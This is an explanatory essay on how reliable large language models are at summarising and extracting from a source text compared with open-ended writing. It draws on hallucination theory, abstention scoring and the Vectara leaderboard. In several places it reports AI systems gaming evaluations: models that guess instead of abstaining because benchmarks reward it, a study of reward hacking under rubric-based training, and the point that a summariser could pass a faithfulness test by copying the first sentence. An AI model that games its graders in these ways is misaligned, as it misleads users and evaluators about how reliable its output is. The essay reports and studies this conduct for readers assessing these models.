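# How dependable large language models are at summarising and extracting information, compared with open-ended generation

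## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained to predict which words come next in a text. People use LLMs, most famously through the chatbot ChatGPT, to write things from scratch. They also use them on existing text, to shorten a report, pull the dates out of a contract or turn a stack of invoices into rows of a database. Summarising and extracting are the leading use among US securities firms.

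Many businesses and regulators consider language models dependable when they work on an existing text and risky when they write from scratch. The strong form of that claim is that condensing and restructuring text is safe to automate, while open-ended writing is not. The weak form is that errors are rarer and easier to find when the model has a source text. A firm that believes the strong form can send out summaries that nobody has read, whereas one that believes only the weak form still has to pay someone to check them, though it can hope the checking will be quick.

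Published advice can resemble the strong form of the claim but be milder. The UK Judiciary, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), lists summarising large bodies of text as a potentially useful task, tells judges to check the summary, and advises against legal research and legal analysis. Judges must still read the underlying documents. But the same list of useful tasks includes composing memoranda and suggesting topics for a presentation, which are open-ended. The judiciary objects to research because chatbots are a poor way to find new information that the judge cannot verify. This objection is about whether the judge can check the output, which only partly overlaps with whether the model had a source.

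In *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a “calculator for words”*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) recommended the models for summarising, extracting facts from an article and answering questions about a pasted text, but warned against using them as search engines. Willison advised pasting any specific facts the model should work with into the request. *Building software on top of Large Language Models* later described structured data extraction as possibly the most economically valuable use of LLMs. The calculator comparison implies more reliability than Willison claimed. Willison conceded that it is flawed because calculators give the same answer every time and LLMs do not, and had also caught search chatbots adding invented material to answers that should have come entirely from their search results.

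### Where the claim came from

The research vocabulary goes back to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, a 2020 paper by Maynez, Narayan and colleagues at Google. It separated open-ended generation, where a model has to invent, from tasks such as summarisation, where the output must stay true to a source. To measure how well the summarisers of the day stayed true to their sources, the researchers collected five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, four written by different systems and one by the BBC's journalist. Three trained annotators then marked every stretch of text that the article did not support.

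For each system, between 73% and 79% of summaries contained at least one word that all three annotators marked. The paper that distinguished the two kinds of task therefore found failures in most outputs from summarisation, the supposedly safe kind.

The journalists did no better, at 77%, because their sentences were introductions to the articles and often contained true facts that the body did not repeat. Systems trained on such pairs learn to add information too. Maynez and colleagues presumed the journalists' additions to be true, but over 90% of the systems' additions were wrong. The systems also misrepresented what was in the article in 17% to 20% of summaries, compared with 7% for the journalists. These were small models trained for a single task, and their error rates are out of date, but the team's distinctions are still in use.

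The claim's other source is an argument about where an unreliable text generator is still useful. Within days of ChatGPT's release, Narayanan and Kapoor (2022) wrote in *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator* that LLMs learn to produce plausible text, with no source of truth in their training. They still saw three kinds of useful task: those where the user can easily check the answer (help with debugging code), those where truth is irrelevant (fiction), and those where part of the training data acts as a source of truth (translation). This source is also dated, since they doubted that people would soon use chatbots in everyday life, and many now do.

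Their list includes fiction, which is as open-ended as any writing, but not summarisation. The popular claim extends their reasoning by treating a document pasted into the request as the missing source of truth. That seems right, but it does not make the output easy to check. A programmer can often confirm a bug as soon as someone points it out, whereas confirming a summary requires going back to the source and doing the reading that the summary was meant to save. The time or money this takes is the verification cost, and the second half of the weak claim depends on it.

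### One clause, four requests

Take a short clause from an invented supply contract:

> The Customer may end this Agreement by giving the Supplier 90 days' written notice. If the Agreement ends before 01/03/2027, the Customer shall pay the Supplier £12,000, unless it ends because of the Supplier's material breach.

A business could ask a model for several things on the strength of it.

| Request | A good output | What settles whether it is right |
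|---|---|---|
| Summarise the clause | The customer can leave on 90 days' written notice but pays £12,000 if the agreement ends before 1 March 2027, unless the supplier's material breach ended it. | The clause |
| Extract four items | Notice period: 90 days. Exit fee: £12,000. Fee applies before: 01/03/2027. Governing law: not stated. | The clause |
| Normalise the items for a database | notice_days: 90; fee: 12000 GBP; fee_before: 2027-03-01; governing_law: empty | The clause and the database's format rules |
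| Write a note for the board on whether customers can usually get out of exit fees like this one | Many different notes could be good | Contract law, the facts of the dispute, judgement |

Summarisation, extraction and normalisation are grounded tasks, because a text supplied with the request determines the correct output. Writing the board note is open-ended generation. It would still be open-ended if the clause were pasted into the request, because the clause contains nothing about how courts treat such fees.

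Normalisation, which rewrites extracted items in one standard form, can introduce errors of its own. The clause does not specify whether 01/03/2027 means 1 March or 3 January, though the pound sign suggests the British order, day first. If so, a model that wrote 2027-01-03 would have copied every digit from the source but ended the exit fee eight weeks early.

Faithfulness means that the output agrees with the supplied source. A summary that gives the notice period as 30 days is unfaithful because it contradicts the clause, an error Maynez and colleagues called an intrinsic hallucination. One that begins "The customer, a retailer in Leeds" is unfaithful because it adds information that is not in the clause, which they called an extrinsic hallucination.

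Factuality is agreement with the world. Suppose a contract sets a notice period of 90 days, and the parties later cut it to 60 in an amendment that the model isn't given. A summary that says 90 days is then faithful to the contract but no longer factual, while one that says 60 days is factual but unfaithful. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary of that passage that describes water as odourless is a hallucination, although it is true.

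"Hallucination" on its own therefore tells a reader little, and researchers disagree about what to count even once they have chosen a source. In the Leeds retailer example, the added phrase makes the summary a hallucinated one under the definition that Maynez and colleagues used. Bao and colleagues would label it benign if the customer really were a Leeds retailer and readers did not mind the addition. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) counts only claims that are false against the chosen source of truth, so a claim that the clause neither supports nor contradicts is "unknown" and is not counted. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) uses a broader definition that includes failure to follow instructions as a faithfulness hallucination, so a full paragraph in reply to a request for one sentence would qualify even if every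 word were right.

Alansari and Luqman also separate riskier tasks from safer ones differently from the popular claim. In their survey, they describe hallucination as mainly a problem in tasks that generate open-ended text, and less common where a model picks from fixed options, as when it labels a review positive or negative. They count summarisation among the riskier tasks, along with translation and question answering, and rate summaries that paraphrase as more prone to error than summaries that select whole sentences from the source. By that reasoning, the extracted fields in the table should be safer than the summary, and a field with a fixed list of permitted values should be safer still.

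None of these definitions covers omissions, where the output leaves out something the reader needed from the source. A low hallucination rate therefore doesn't rule out useless summaries. "The customer can end the agreement on 90 days' written notice" is faithful to the source, but a manager who acts on it may owe £12,000. Maynez and colleagues told their annotators to judge only hallucinations and ignore other aspects of the summary's quality. They also pointed out that a summariser could easily game an automatic test of whether the source supports the summary by copying the document's first sentence.

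For extraction, the standard measures cover both wrong items and missed ones. Precision is the share of extracted items that are correct, and recall is the share of all the correct items that the model extracted. If a contract contains five items that a firm wants, and a model returns four items, three of them correct, its precision is 75% (three of four) and its recall is 60% (three of five).

Abstention means declining to answer, or leaving a field blank, instead of guessing. If a contract doesn't name its governing law, the correct output is an abstention such as "Governing law: not stated". A model that filled in "England and Wales" because of the pound sign might well be right about which law applies, but it would be guessing.

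Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) sits between the two kinds of task. The system searches for documents and has the model answer from them. In the common version that Willison describes, software turns the user's question into search queries and feeds the results back to the model. Suppose a manager asks, without attaching anything, what it would cost to leave the supplier in January 2027. If the search returns the clause above, the task is close to a grounded one. If it returns a superseded draft with a fee of £8,000, the model can be faithful to the draft and still give the manager the wrong figure. If it returns nothing useful, the model may answer closed-book, from its training alone.

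Liu and colleagues distinguish tasks by what counts as the truth, how much of it the model is given, and which source takes priority when sources conflict. In summarisation the truth is the document, all of which the model is given, whereas a closed-book question is judged against the world and comes with no source text. In RAG the truth is the whole document collection plus general knowledge, but the model is given only what the search returned. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) likewise treats content that goes beyond the retrieved text as a faithfulness error. A test of faithfulness alone will pass the £8,000 answer, so a firm that buys a RAG system also needs to know how often the search fails.

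### What a failure rate counts

Published failure rates use denominators different enough to reverse a comparison. Some researchers report the share of claims that are wrong, others the share of summaries or responses with at least one error, and others the share of questions answered incorrectly.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) mixes all of these within a few paragraphs. Its chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* covers prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing switched on. It shows errors in 4.5% of the factual claims made by the gpt-5-thinking model, and at least one major error in 4.8% of its responses. These percentages are close but measure different things, since the per-claim figure includes minor errors and the per-response figure leaves them out. Responses averaged 7.2 correct claims, so about 7.5 claims in all. If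 errors fell independently at 4.5% per claim, roughly 29% of responses would contain an error of some size.

The measured improvement depends on whether errors are counted by claim or by response. Compared with OpenAI's older o3 model, gpt-5-thinking had a 65% lower error rate per claim and 78% fewer responses with a major error. These figures also depend on the grader, another model that agreed with human checkers on 75% of claims. OpenAI has since replaced both models, but newer figures still depend on the unit and the grader.

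Abstention complicates rates per question. The system card includes results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with no web access. The gpt-5-thinking-mini model got 22% right and 26% wrong, and o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. The rest were abstentions, 52% and 1% respectively, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* spells out. By accuracy o4-mini wins narrowly. Its error rate is worse on any denominator, but how much worse depends heavily on which one the tester picks:

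| Wrong answers as a share of | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 26% | 75% |
| Questions attempted | 54% | 76% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

The bottom row shows how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, counting only the questions it does not answer correctly. A figure of 99% there is easy to misread as meaning that the model is wrong 99% of the time.

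The choice of test material matters as much as the denominator. In *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), OpenAI reports errors per claim and per response. The prompts were selected because the models were likely to fail on them, and OpenAI warns that the results do not reflect everyday use. Bao and colleagues likewise kept only summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed.

Error rates per claim and per summary can be converted into each other if we assume that errors in different claims are independent. If each claim has a probability *p* of being unsupported, the chance that a summary with *n* claims contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1% and ten claims per summary, about 9.6% of summaries would contain an error. To reduce that to 1% of summaries, the per-claim rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

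Independence is a strong assumption, because a model that misreads who the supplier is will probably get several claims wrong in the same summary. In a set of 1,000 summaries with ten claims each, 100 of the 10,000 claims might be unsupported. Those errors would affect about 96 summaries if they were independent, ten if they were bunched as tightly as possible, and 100 if no two fell in the same summary. The per-summary error rate can therefore be anywhere from 1% to 10%, and the independent figure is near the top of that range. A firm that must correct or discard any summary with an error would have fewer to deal with if the errors were bunched.

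Length also has a large effect. At the same 1% error rate per claim, a report that makes 100 independent claims has a 63% chance of containing at least one error. Open-ended documents are often longer than summaries, so they would look less reliable per document even if the model's error rate per claim were the same. A fair test has to compare like units, such as individual claims, or at least state how many claims each output makes.

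## Why a source text should reduce errors, and why some remain

An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

P(*w*₁ *w*₂ … *w*ₙ) = P(*w*₁) × P(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *w*₁ … *w*ₙ₋₁)

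The text so far includes the user's request. Suppose the model has to continue its answer from "The notice period is". If the user pasted nothing, the model can rely only on its training. Supply contracts commonly use 30, 60 or 90 days, so the probability spreads across all of them. If the request includes the clause from the previous section, the probabilities also depend on the words "90 days' written notice", and nearly all the probability should move to 90. The model can copy or rephrase the clause instead of recalling.

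The rest of the mechanism stays the same. Training still shapes every probability, and no step compares the finished sentence with the clause.

### Errors that come from training

The best-known explanation of why recall fails comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), whose *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, revises a preprint that OpenAI released in 2025. Their argument starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection. They assume that this collection contains no falsehoods, so bad data cannot explain any falsehoods the model produces.

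They replace the question of how often a model writes something false with an easier one, which is how well it could sort true statements from false ones. Any language model can act as a sorter. Take a statement, look up the probability that the model gives it, and accept the statement if that probability is above a cutoff. The cutoff is 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. The sorter's test consists half of true statements, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and half of false ones picked at random. Kalai and colleagues prove that

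model's error rate ≥ 2 × sorter's error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the cutoff and the share of real text that those statements make up. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions just by rescaling those probabilities.

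For example, suppose the birthdays of 100 people come up equally often, and a model has learned 80 of them but has no information about the other 20. For each of those 20 people, it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. The sorter accepts the 80 true statements the model has learned and rejects every statement about the other 20 people, true or false. It therefore gets 20% of the true statements wrong and none of the false ones, which is an error rate of 10% on the half-and-half test. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.3%. With δ at zero, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 10% − 0.3% = 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

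In practice nobody can count the facts that a model never saw, so Kalai and colleagues borrow an estimator from Alan Turing. The share of a sample made up of items that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. They call this share the singleton rate. Suppose a training set has 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else. The singleton rate is 20%, and a pretrained model should get roughly 20% or more of birthday questions wrong. The full theorem, which holds with at least 99% probability, subtracts some corrections:

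error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *N* is the number of training examples and |E| is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for birthdays. With δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum is 18% for 100 million examples and under 8% for one million.

A model may well have memorised facts that it saw only once. These singletons matter because they indicate how many other facts never appeared in the training data.

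The theorem also requires facts to be arbitrary, with no pattern from which a model could work out one answer from the others. Birthdays are arbitrary in this sense, but spelling and grammar follow patterns, so models that invent dates rarely misspell them. Capital cities are arbitrary too, but they appear so often that their singleton rate is close to zero, and models seldom get them wrong. Books and articles are usually mentioned in several places, so their singleton rate should also be low, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles. A low singleton rate therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy, which is consistent with the theorem because it sets only a lower bound on errors.

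Developers train models further after pretraining, and the bound allows this training to remove errors by making the model less calibrated in the sense that δ measures. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Horokh and Rizzo's (2026) notes on a lecture by Kalai, gives the example of a model that always replies "I don't know". It makes no errors, which the formula permits because δ is then close to 1. Kalai and colleagues think later training has removed only some errors because of how developers score their models.

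### Why models guess

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a model with any chance of being right does better on average by answering. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth could rate it below an answer containing hallucinations. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that guessing raises a model's expected score on multiple-choice tests even when the model has no relevant knowledge. It also argues that models trained on such rewards keep guessing in tasks where declining would be correct.

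The cure is an old one from school exams, which is to deduct *L* points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average and abstaining earns zero. Answering is better only when

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

With no penalty the threshold is zero. A penalty of 1 puts it at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. (The 2025 preprint pairs 75% with a penalty of 2, which is a slip.)

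The same calculation can be done in money. Suppose that filling in a contract date correctly saves a firm £2 of a clerk's time and that a wrong date costs it £38 on average. *L* is then 19 and the threshold is 95%. If the model is 90% likely to be right that 01/03/2027 means 1 March, filling in the field loses the firm £2 on average (0.9 × £2 − 0.1 × £38 = −£2). The firm should want the model to leave the field blank and ask a person, but a developer who ranks models by accuracy will prefer one that fills in the date.

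Kalai and colleagues showed how this preference works against a safeguard. They tested four leading models of the time on SimpleQA's short factual questions, first normally and then with a consistency check, in which the model answered twice and abstained unless its answers agreed. For GPT-5, the check cut wrong answers from 44% of questions to 14%, but it also cut right answers from 49% to 42%, so the model looked worse when judged by accuracy. When each wrong answer lost a point, its score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. The other three models showed the same pattern.

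The researchers propose stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust to it. Models respond to such instructions, sometimes drastically. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of the questions when nobody told it how they would be scored, and on under 2% when told to make its best guess. Its accuracy rose from 16% to 22%, and its error rate rose from 21% to 77%.

Getting a model to abstain at the right threshold is harder. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by never answering. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews similar results from other groups. In one, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of items although the instructed threshold was 10%. In others, the wording of the option to abstain made more difference than the size of the penalty. One study it covers found that models hardly changed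 how often they abstained as the stated penalty rose, but that scores improved when the researchers applied the cutoff themselves to the models' reported confidence. A firm that writes "answer only if you are 95% sure" into its instructions may therefore not get a 95% threshold.

For longer outputs such as summaries, training can instead reward a model for including one more plausible point. Developers often train models on rubrics, which are lists of points for a grader to check. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded a response for containing something, while 8.6% concerned things to avoid. Training raised satisfaction of the first kind of item from 27.6% to 42.5%, while satisfaction of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Graders may make this worse. According to *On the Fundamental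 Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and models that grade other models favour longer responses even when these contain errors.

### What changes when the model has a source

When a request includes a source text, the premise that facts are arbitrary no longer holds. The notice period in a new contract can't be predicted beforehand, but once the clause is in the request, the answer follows from the text. The rule for finding it is also much the same from one contract to the next, so the model can learn it from other documents, as it learns grammar. The singleton rate is then no longer a useful guide, because almost every request with a long document attached is unique, and being unique no longer implies errors.

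The more general bound, with the sorter, still applies when the model has a source, because Kalai and colleagues prove a version for models that respond to prompts, and a pasted document is part of the prompt. A pretrained model that cannot tell faithful summaries of a document from unfaithful ones will still write unfaithful ones. The source changes how hard the sorting is. Checking "90 days" against one clause is easy, but deciding whether a sentence fairly represents a 200-page agreement can be very hard. This gives some theoretical support to the weak form of the claim, that errors are rarer with a source, but none to the strong form. It also suggests that a source should help less as the task moves from copying to judgement.

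Rewards for guessing also remain when a model has a source text. OpenAI's preprint points out that accuracy scoring favours a guess whenever a search doesn't produce a confident answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) therefore scores retrieval products with a penalty of 4 for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile only at 80% confidence or more. It doesn't tell the products about the penalty, because it aims to measure how they behave as sold. Extraction tests have the same problem if they count every blank field as a miss, since a model tuned to such a test would score better by guessing.

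### Errors that a source does not prevent

A model can have all the necessary information in its prompt and still fail to use it. The preprint gives the example of asking how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 wrongly answered 2 or 3. It received the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes its letters harder to count. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly. However, some reasoning models make more errors than simpler ones when they summarise.

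Kalai and colleagues also give an older example, the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He", such a model uses only "out of", so it cannot determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" is correct and must be wrong at least half the time. Current models can process whole documents, but combining distant passages is still harder than copying one. For example, a contract may give the notice period in clause 4, an exception in clause 19 and an amendment in a schedule at the back. The correct answer then appears nowhere in the contract as a phrase the model could copy.

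**Compressing a qualified statement** can cause errors even when every word comes from the source. For example, the summary "The customer pays £12,000 if the agreement ends before 1 March 2027" has the right sum and date, but it is false if the agreement ended because of the supplier's material breach. A summary must leave something out, and conditions are easy to cut because the sentence still reads well without them. The theory would count this sentence as an error, but it can't be used to predict how often a model will make errors like it.

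**Choosing what matters** is outside the theory, because the theory divides responses only into valid ones and errors. The earlier summary that gave the 90 days' notice but left out the fee counts as valid, even if the reader needed to know about the fee. OpenAI's preprint describes a related limitation. If someone asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles, the mistake can't be detected from the question and answer alone.

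Another cause of error is **conflict between the source and the model's memory**. Each token's probability depends on both the prompt and the training, which usually favour the same output. When a document contains something unusual, such as a notice period of 37 days or a recently changed drug dose, training favours the more familiar version. Alansari and Luqman list biases in the training data among the causes of statements that contradict a source. Models can also add unsupported details from memory, as in their example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* but adds a date for the manuscript. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, describe models that responded to Arabic prompts with ravioli, whiskey and Western names. The only cue in that case was the language of the request, which is much weaker than an explicit sentence in a contract,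 so the example shows that training influences output but not how often it overrides a source.

If the mechanism works as described, the risk is highest for unusual details. This is a problem for a lawyer reviewing a stack of contracts, who is often looking for the terms that differ from the standard ones. If a model replaces an unusual term with a standard one, the summary still looks reasonable.

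### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Several papers claim to prove that no language model can be free of hallucination. The best known, *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), uses Georg Cantor's diagonalisation method. The proof numbers the models in a list 0, 1, 2 and so on, and numbers all possible inputs in the same way. It then defines the correct answer to input 0 as something other than model 0's answer, the correct answer to input 1 as something other than model 1's answer, and so on down the list. Every model in the list therefore gets at least one input wrong. The paper extends the method to show that each model errs on infinitely many inputs, and that any LLM a computer can run will hallucinate under some definition of the correct answers.

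The mathematics is sound, but the "truth" in it is a function built to disagree with the models, and real documents such as contracts aren't written that way. The proof shows that bad inputs exist, but not how often a user would meet one. Even infinitely many bad inputs can be rare. For example, infinitely many whole numbers end in nine zeros, but a random ten-digit number has only a one-in-a-billion chance of being one of them. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this argument formally. It proves a stronger impossibility result, in which every model fails infinitely often on the same truth, but argues that the probability of failure can still be tiny.

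These proofs also depend on what counts as a failure. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) illustrates its proof with a request for a grammatical sentence that the model cannot generate. Any sentence the model produces contradicts the request, and the paper counts silence or refusal as failing the task. Most businesses would consider a refusal correct in that case. If a system is allowed to abstain, it is easy to build one that never hallucinates. OpenAI's preprint describes one that combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

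Such a system may be useless. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) argues that the real question is coverage, meaning how many inputs a system can answer without ever hallucinating. That seems the right question, but the paper is theoretical and does not estimate coverage for any practical task.

A second line of theory is statistical. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, the forerunner of the argument about birthdays, Kalai and Vempala showed that a calibrated model hallucinates at roughly the rate at which facts are missing from its training data. Their basic bound weakened as the training set grew, which left some hope that enough data would solve the problem. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) use the same framework and define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. They prove that a model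 that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate, so more data alone does not help as long as the model keeps innovating.

Das and Srivastava's framework has no prompts, and it assumes that all statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true. They expect their conclusions to hold, and perhaps strengthen, in more realistic settings. That is plausible for closed-book questions, but it seems wrong for a model with a source text. A faithful summary of a contract signed yesterday consists almost entirely of statements that were not in the training data, and a contract that specifies 90 days makes "90 days" far more likely to be true than "30 days".

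A simple extraction program can illustrate coverage. It could fill in a contract's notice period only when it finds a number directly before the words "days' written notice", and otherwise leave the field blank. It would never invent a number, but it would leave the field blank for every contract that says "three months", and someone would have to read those contracts.

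## Benchmark tests of summarisation

In theory, models should make fewer errors when they work from a source text, but the theory doesn't predict how often they will fail. The most popular attempt to measure this for summaries is a public leaderboard that Vectara has run since 2023. Vectara builds RAG systems and sells software that detects and corrects hallucinations, so it has a commercial interest in customers worrying about them, but it describes its method in enough detail for outsiders to interpret the results.

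### How the leaderboard works

Vectara gives every model the same texts and the same prompt. Since November 2025, the prompt has asked for a concise, factual summary that uses only information in the text, without inference. The summary must keep the text's tone and be no more than 20% of its length. If a text is unreadable or has too little content, the model should reply only that it cannot summarise it.

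The company then runs each summary and its source through a separate detector model, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), which returns a score from 0 to 1. Any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries below that cut-off. A summary with one wrong date therefore counts the same as one with several invented passages, and a summary that scores 0.51 counts as clean.

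Vectara's leaderboard tests whether summaries are faithful to their source, so a true fact that the model adds from memory counts as an error. Vectara gives a practical reason for this choice in the documentation for the older version, the *Hallucination Leaderboard*. Checking a summary against its source requires only an understanding of language, whereas checking closed-book answers would require knowledge of the answers.

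A model could lower its hallucination rate by declining to summarise difficult texts. Vectara therefore also publishes an answer rate, which is the share of texts that the model summarised. Its chart of the best 25 models includes only those that answered at least 95%. A model with a 95% answer rate and a 3.3% hallucination rate could still have a rate as high as 8.1% if it had summarised every text, since it might have hallucinated on all those it declined.

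On the new version, each model's rate covers only the texts that model answered, so two models can be scored on slightly different sets of texts. The older version avoided this problem because Vectara calculated the rates from the 831 documents, out of 1,000, that every model had summarised. The rest contained words that set off at least one model's content filter, although none of the material was illicit.

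### From about 1% to more than 10%

The older documents were short and came mainly from CNN and Daily Mail news stories. By August 2025, the best models made very few errors that HHEM could detect when summarising them. Vectara listed error rates of 0.6% for Ant Group's Finix-S1-32B, 0.7% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini on its high reasoning setting. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, was at 1.9%. With 831 documents, the three lowest rates correspond to five, six and seven summaries with detected errors, so the order of the leading models was almost meaningless.

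Vectara noticed the same clustering and introduced a new set of 7,731 texts in November 2025. Some are as long as 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words), and they come from ten fields that include law, medicine, finance and technology. About half are simple, such as a news feature on how to stop a panic attack. The rest are complex, and the company's example is a page from a chip manual on how the voltages at 16 pins determine the way a device starts up. Two of those pins select an Ethernet mode, but only if five others have selected starting up over a network. A summary of that page has to link the condition to the right pins.

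Most of the models that appear in both sets of results did much worse on the new texts:

| Model | Old texts, August 2025 | New texts, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% to 4.9%, depending on the reasoning setting | over 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | over 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.7% or 14.3%, depending on the version | over 10% |

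Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate at the launch, at 3.3%. Models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM were close behind. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released as its most capable model, hallucinated in 13.6% of its summaries. With this many texts, chance would move a rate of 3.3% by only about 0.4 percentage points either way, so it does not explain the gap between the two Google models. Developers have since replaced most of the models in the table, so the launch figures are most useful as evidence about the test and about how much models of the same generation can differ.

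Vectara changed the length, difficulty, subject matter and prompt all at once, so it is hard to tell which change caused the increase. When the company sorted the texts in the new set into ten groups by length, hallucination rates generally rose with length. Rates were also consistently higher for complex texts than for simple ones.

Part of the length effect may arise simply because longer summaries contain more claims, any of which could be wrong. On the old texts, most models' summaries averaged between 60 and 120 words. The new prompt allows summaries of the longest texts to run to nearly 5,000 words. Suppose a model gets 0.3% of its claims wrong, independently, however long the text is. Then 1.5% of its summaries will contain an error if each has five claims, and 11.3% will if each has 40. A model could therefore go from near the top of the old table to an error rate above 10% on the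 new one without becoming less accurate per claim.

HHEM gives one score to the whole summary, so the published rates can't be used to tell how much of the increase comes from longer summaries having more statements that could be wrong, and how much from models processing long documents less accurately. In either case, a firm that has to correct or discard every summary with an error will have more work with long documents. Asking for shorter summaries would help if summary length explains most of the increase, but splitting the document into parts might be better if the model has trouble with long documents.

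### Do reasoning models do worse?

Many of the models above 10% at the launch were reasoning models. Vectara named Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1. A common explanation is that these models draw conclusions from the text and include them in the summary. Given the supply contract from earlier, such a model might write that the customer should wait until March 2027 to leave. This is sensible advice, but it would count as a hallucination because the clause doesn't contain it and the prompt forbids inference.

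If reasoning itself were the cause, the same model should do worse when it reasons more. The August 2025 results can be used as a rough test of this, because Vectara ran several models at more than one setting. Comparing DeepSeek's V3 and R1 is also useful, because DeepSeek built R1 by training V3's base model to reason.

| Model | Less or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 1.4% |
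| o4-mini | 6.8% | 5.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3.9% | 14.3% |

Only the DeepSeek pair clearly fits the explanation. R1's summaries were shorter than V3's, at 77 words on average against 88, so length doesn't explain the gap. But the gap disappeared in later versions, with the March 2025 V3 at 8.0% and the May 2025 R1 at 7.7%. The differences for Claude and Gemini are too small to mean much on 831 documents. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern, with more reasoning removing over two thirds of its hallucinated summaries, even though it also made the summaries longer (96 words against 84).

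The University of Hong Kong's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* is further evidence that reasoning does not generally make models less reliable. It tested 37 Chinese and American models, 15 of them reasoning models, on factuality and faithfulness in Chinese. GPT-5 came first in its thinking mode and second in the mode that adjusts the amount of reasoning automatically.

Reasoning models could still do worse on long and difficult texts, which give a model more to draw conclusions from. GPT-5's results on the new texts would be consistent with that. But the launch results compare different models, which differ in much more than reasoning. A hallucination rate also doesn't distinguish a reasonable inference from an invented date, so it can't confirm that the extra hallucinations from reasoning models are inferences. On this evidence, a buyer shouldn't avoid reasoning models as a class for summarising.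 It would be better to test the particular model on the firm's own documents, with reasoning turned up and down.

### How good are the detectors?

All of these rates depend on HHEM, which makes mistakes of its own. A detector can miss hallucinated summaries, and it can flag clean ones. If its recall is the share of hallucinated summaries that it catches, and its false alarm rate is the share of clean summaries that it flags, then

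measured rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

A hypothetical detector with a recall of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5% would flag 6.1% of summaries from a model that hallucinates in 2% of them, and 16% from a model that hallucinates in 20%. It would overstate the better model's hallucination rate about three times and understate the worse model's, shrinking a tenfold difference to less than threefold.

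Testing how well real detectors work requires summaries labelled by hand. Bao and colleagues, most of whom work at Vectara, did this labelling for FaithBench, using material from the old leaderboard. They chose 75 passages, each with summaries by ten models, and favoured passages where five popular detectors disagreed about most of the summaries. Some passages were designed to mislead models, for example by mixing facts about two unrelated people in the same profession to see whether a model would confuse them.

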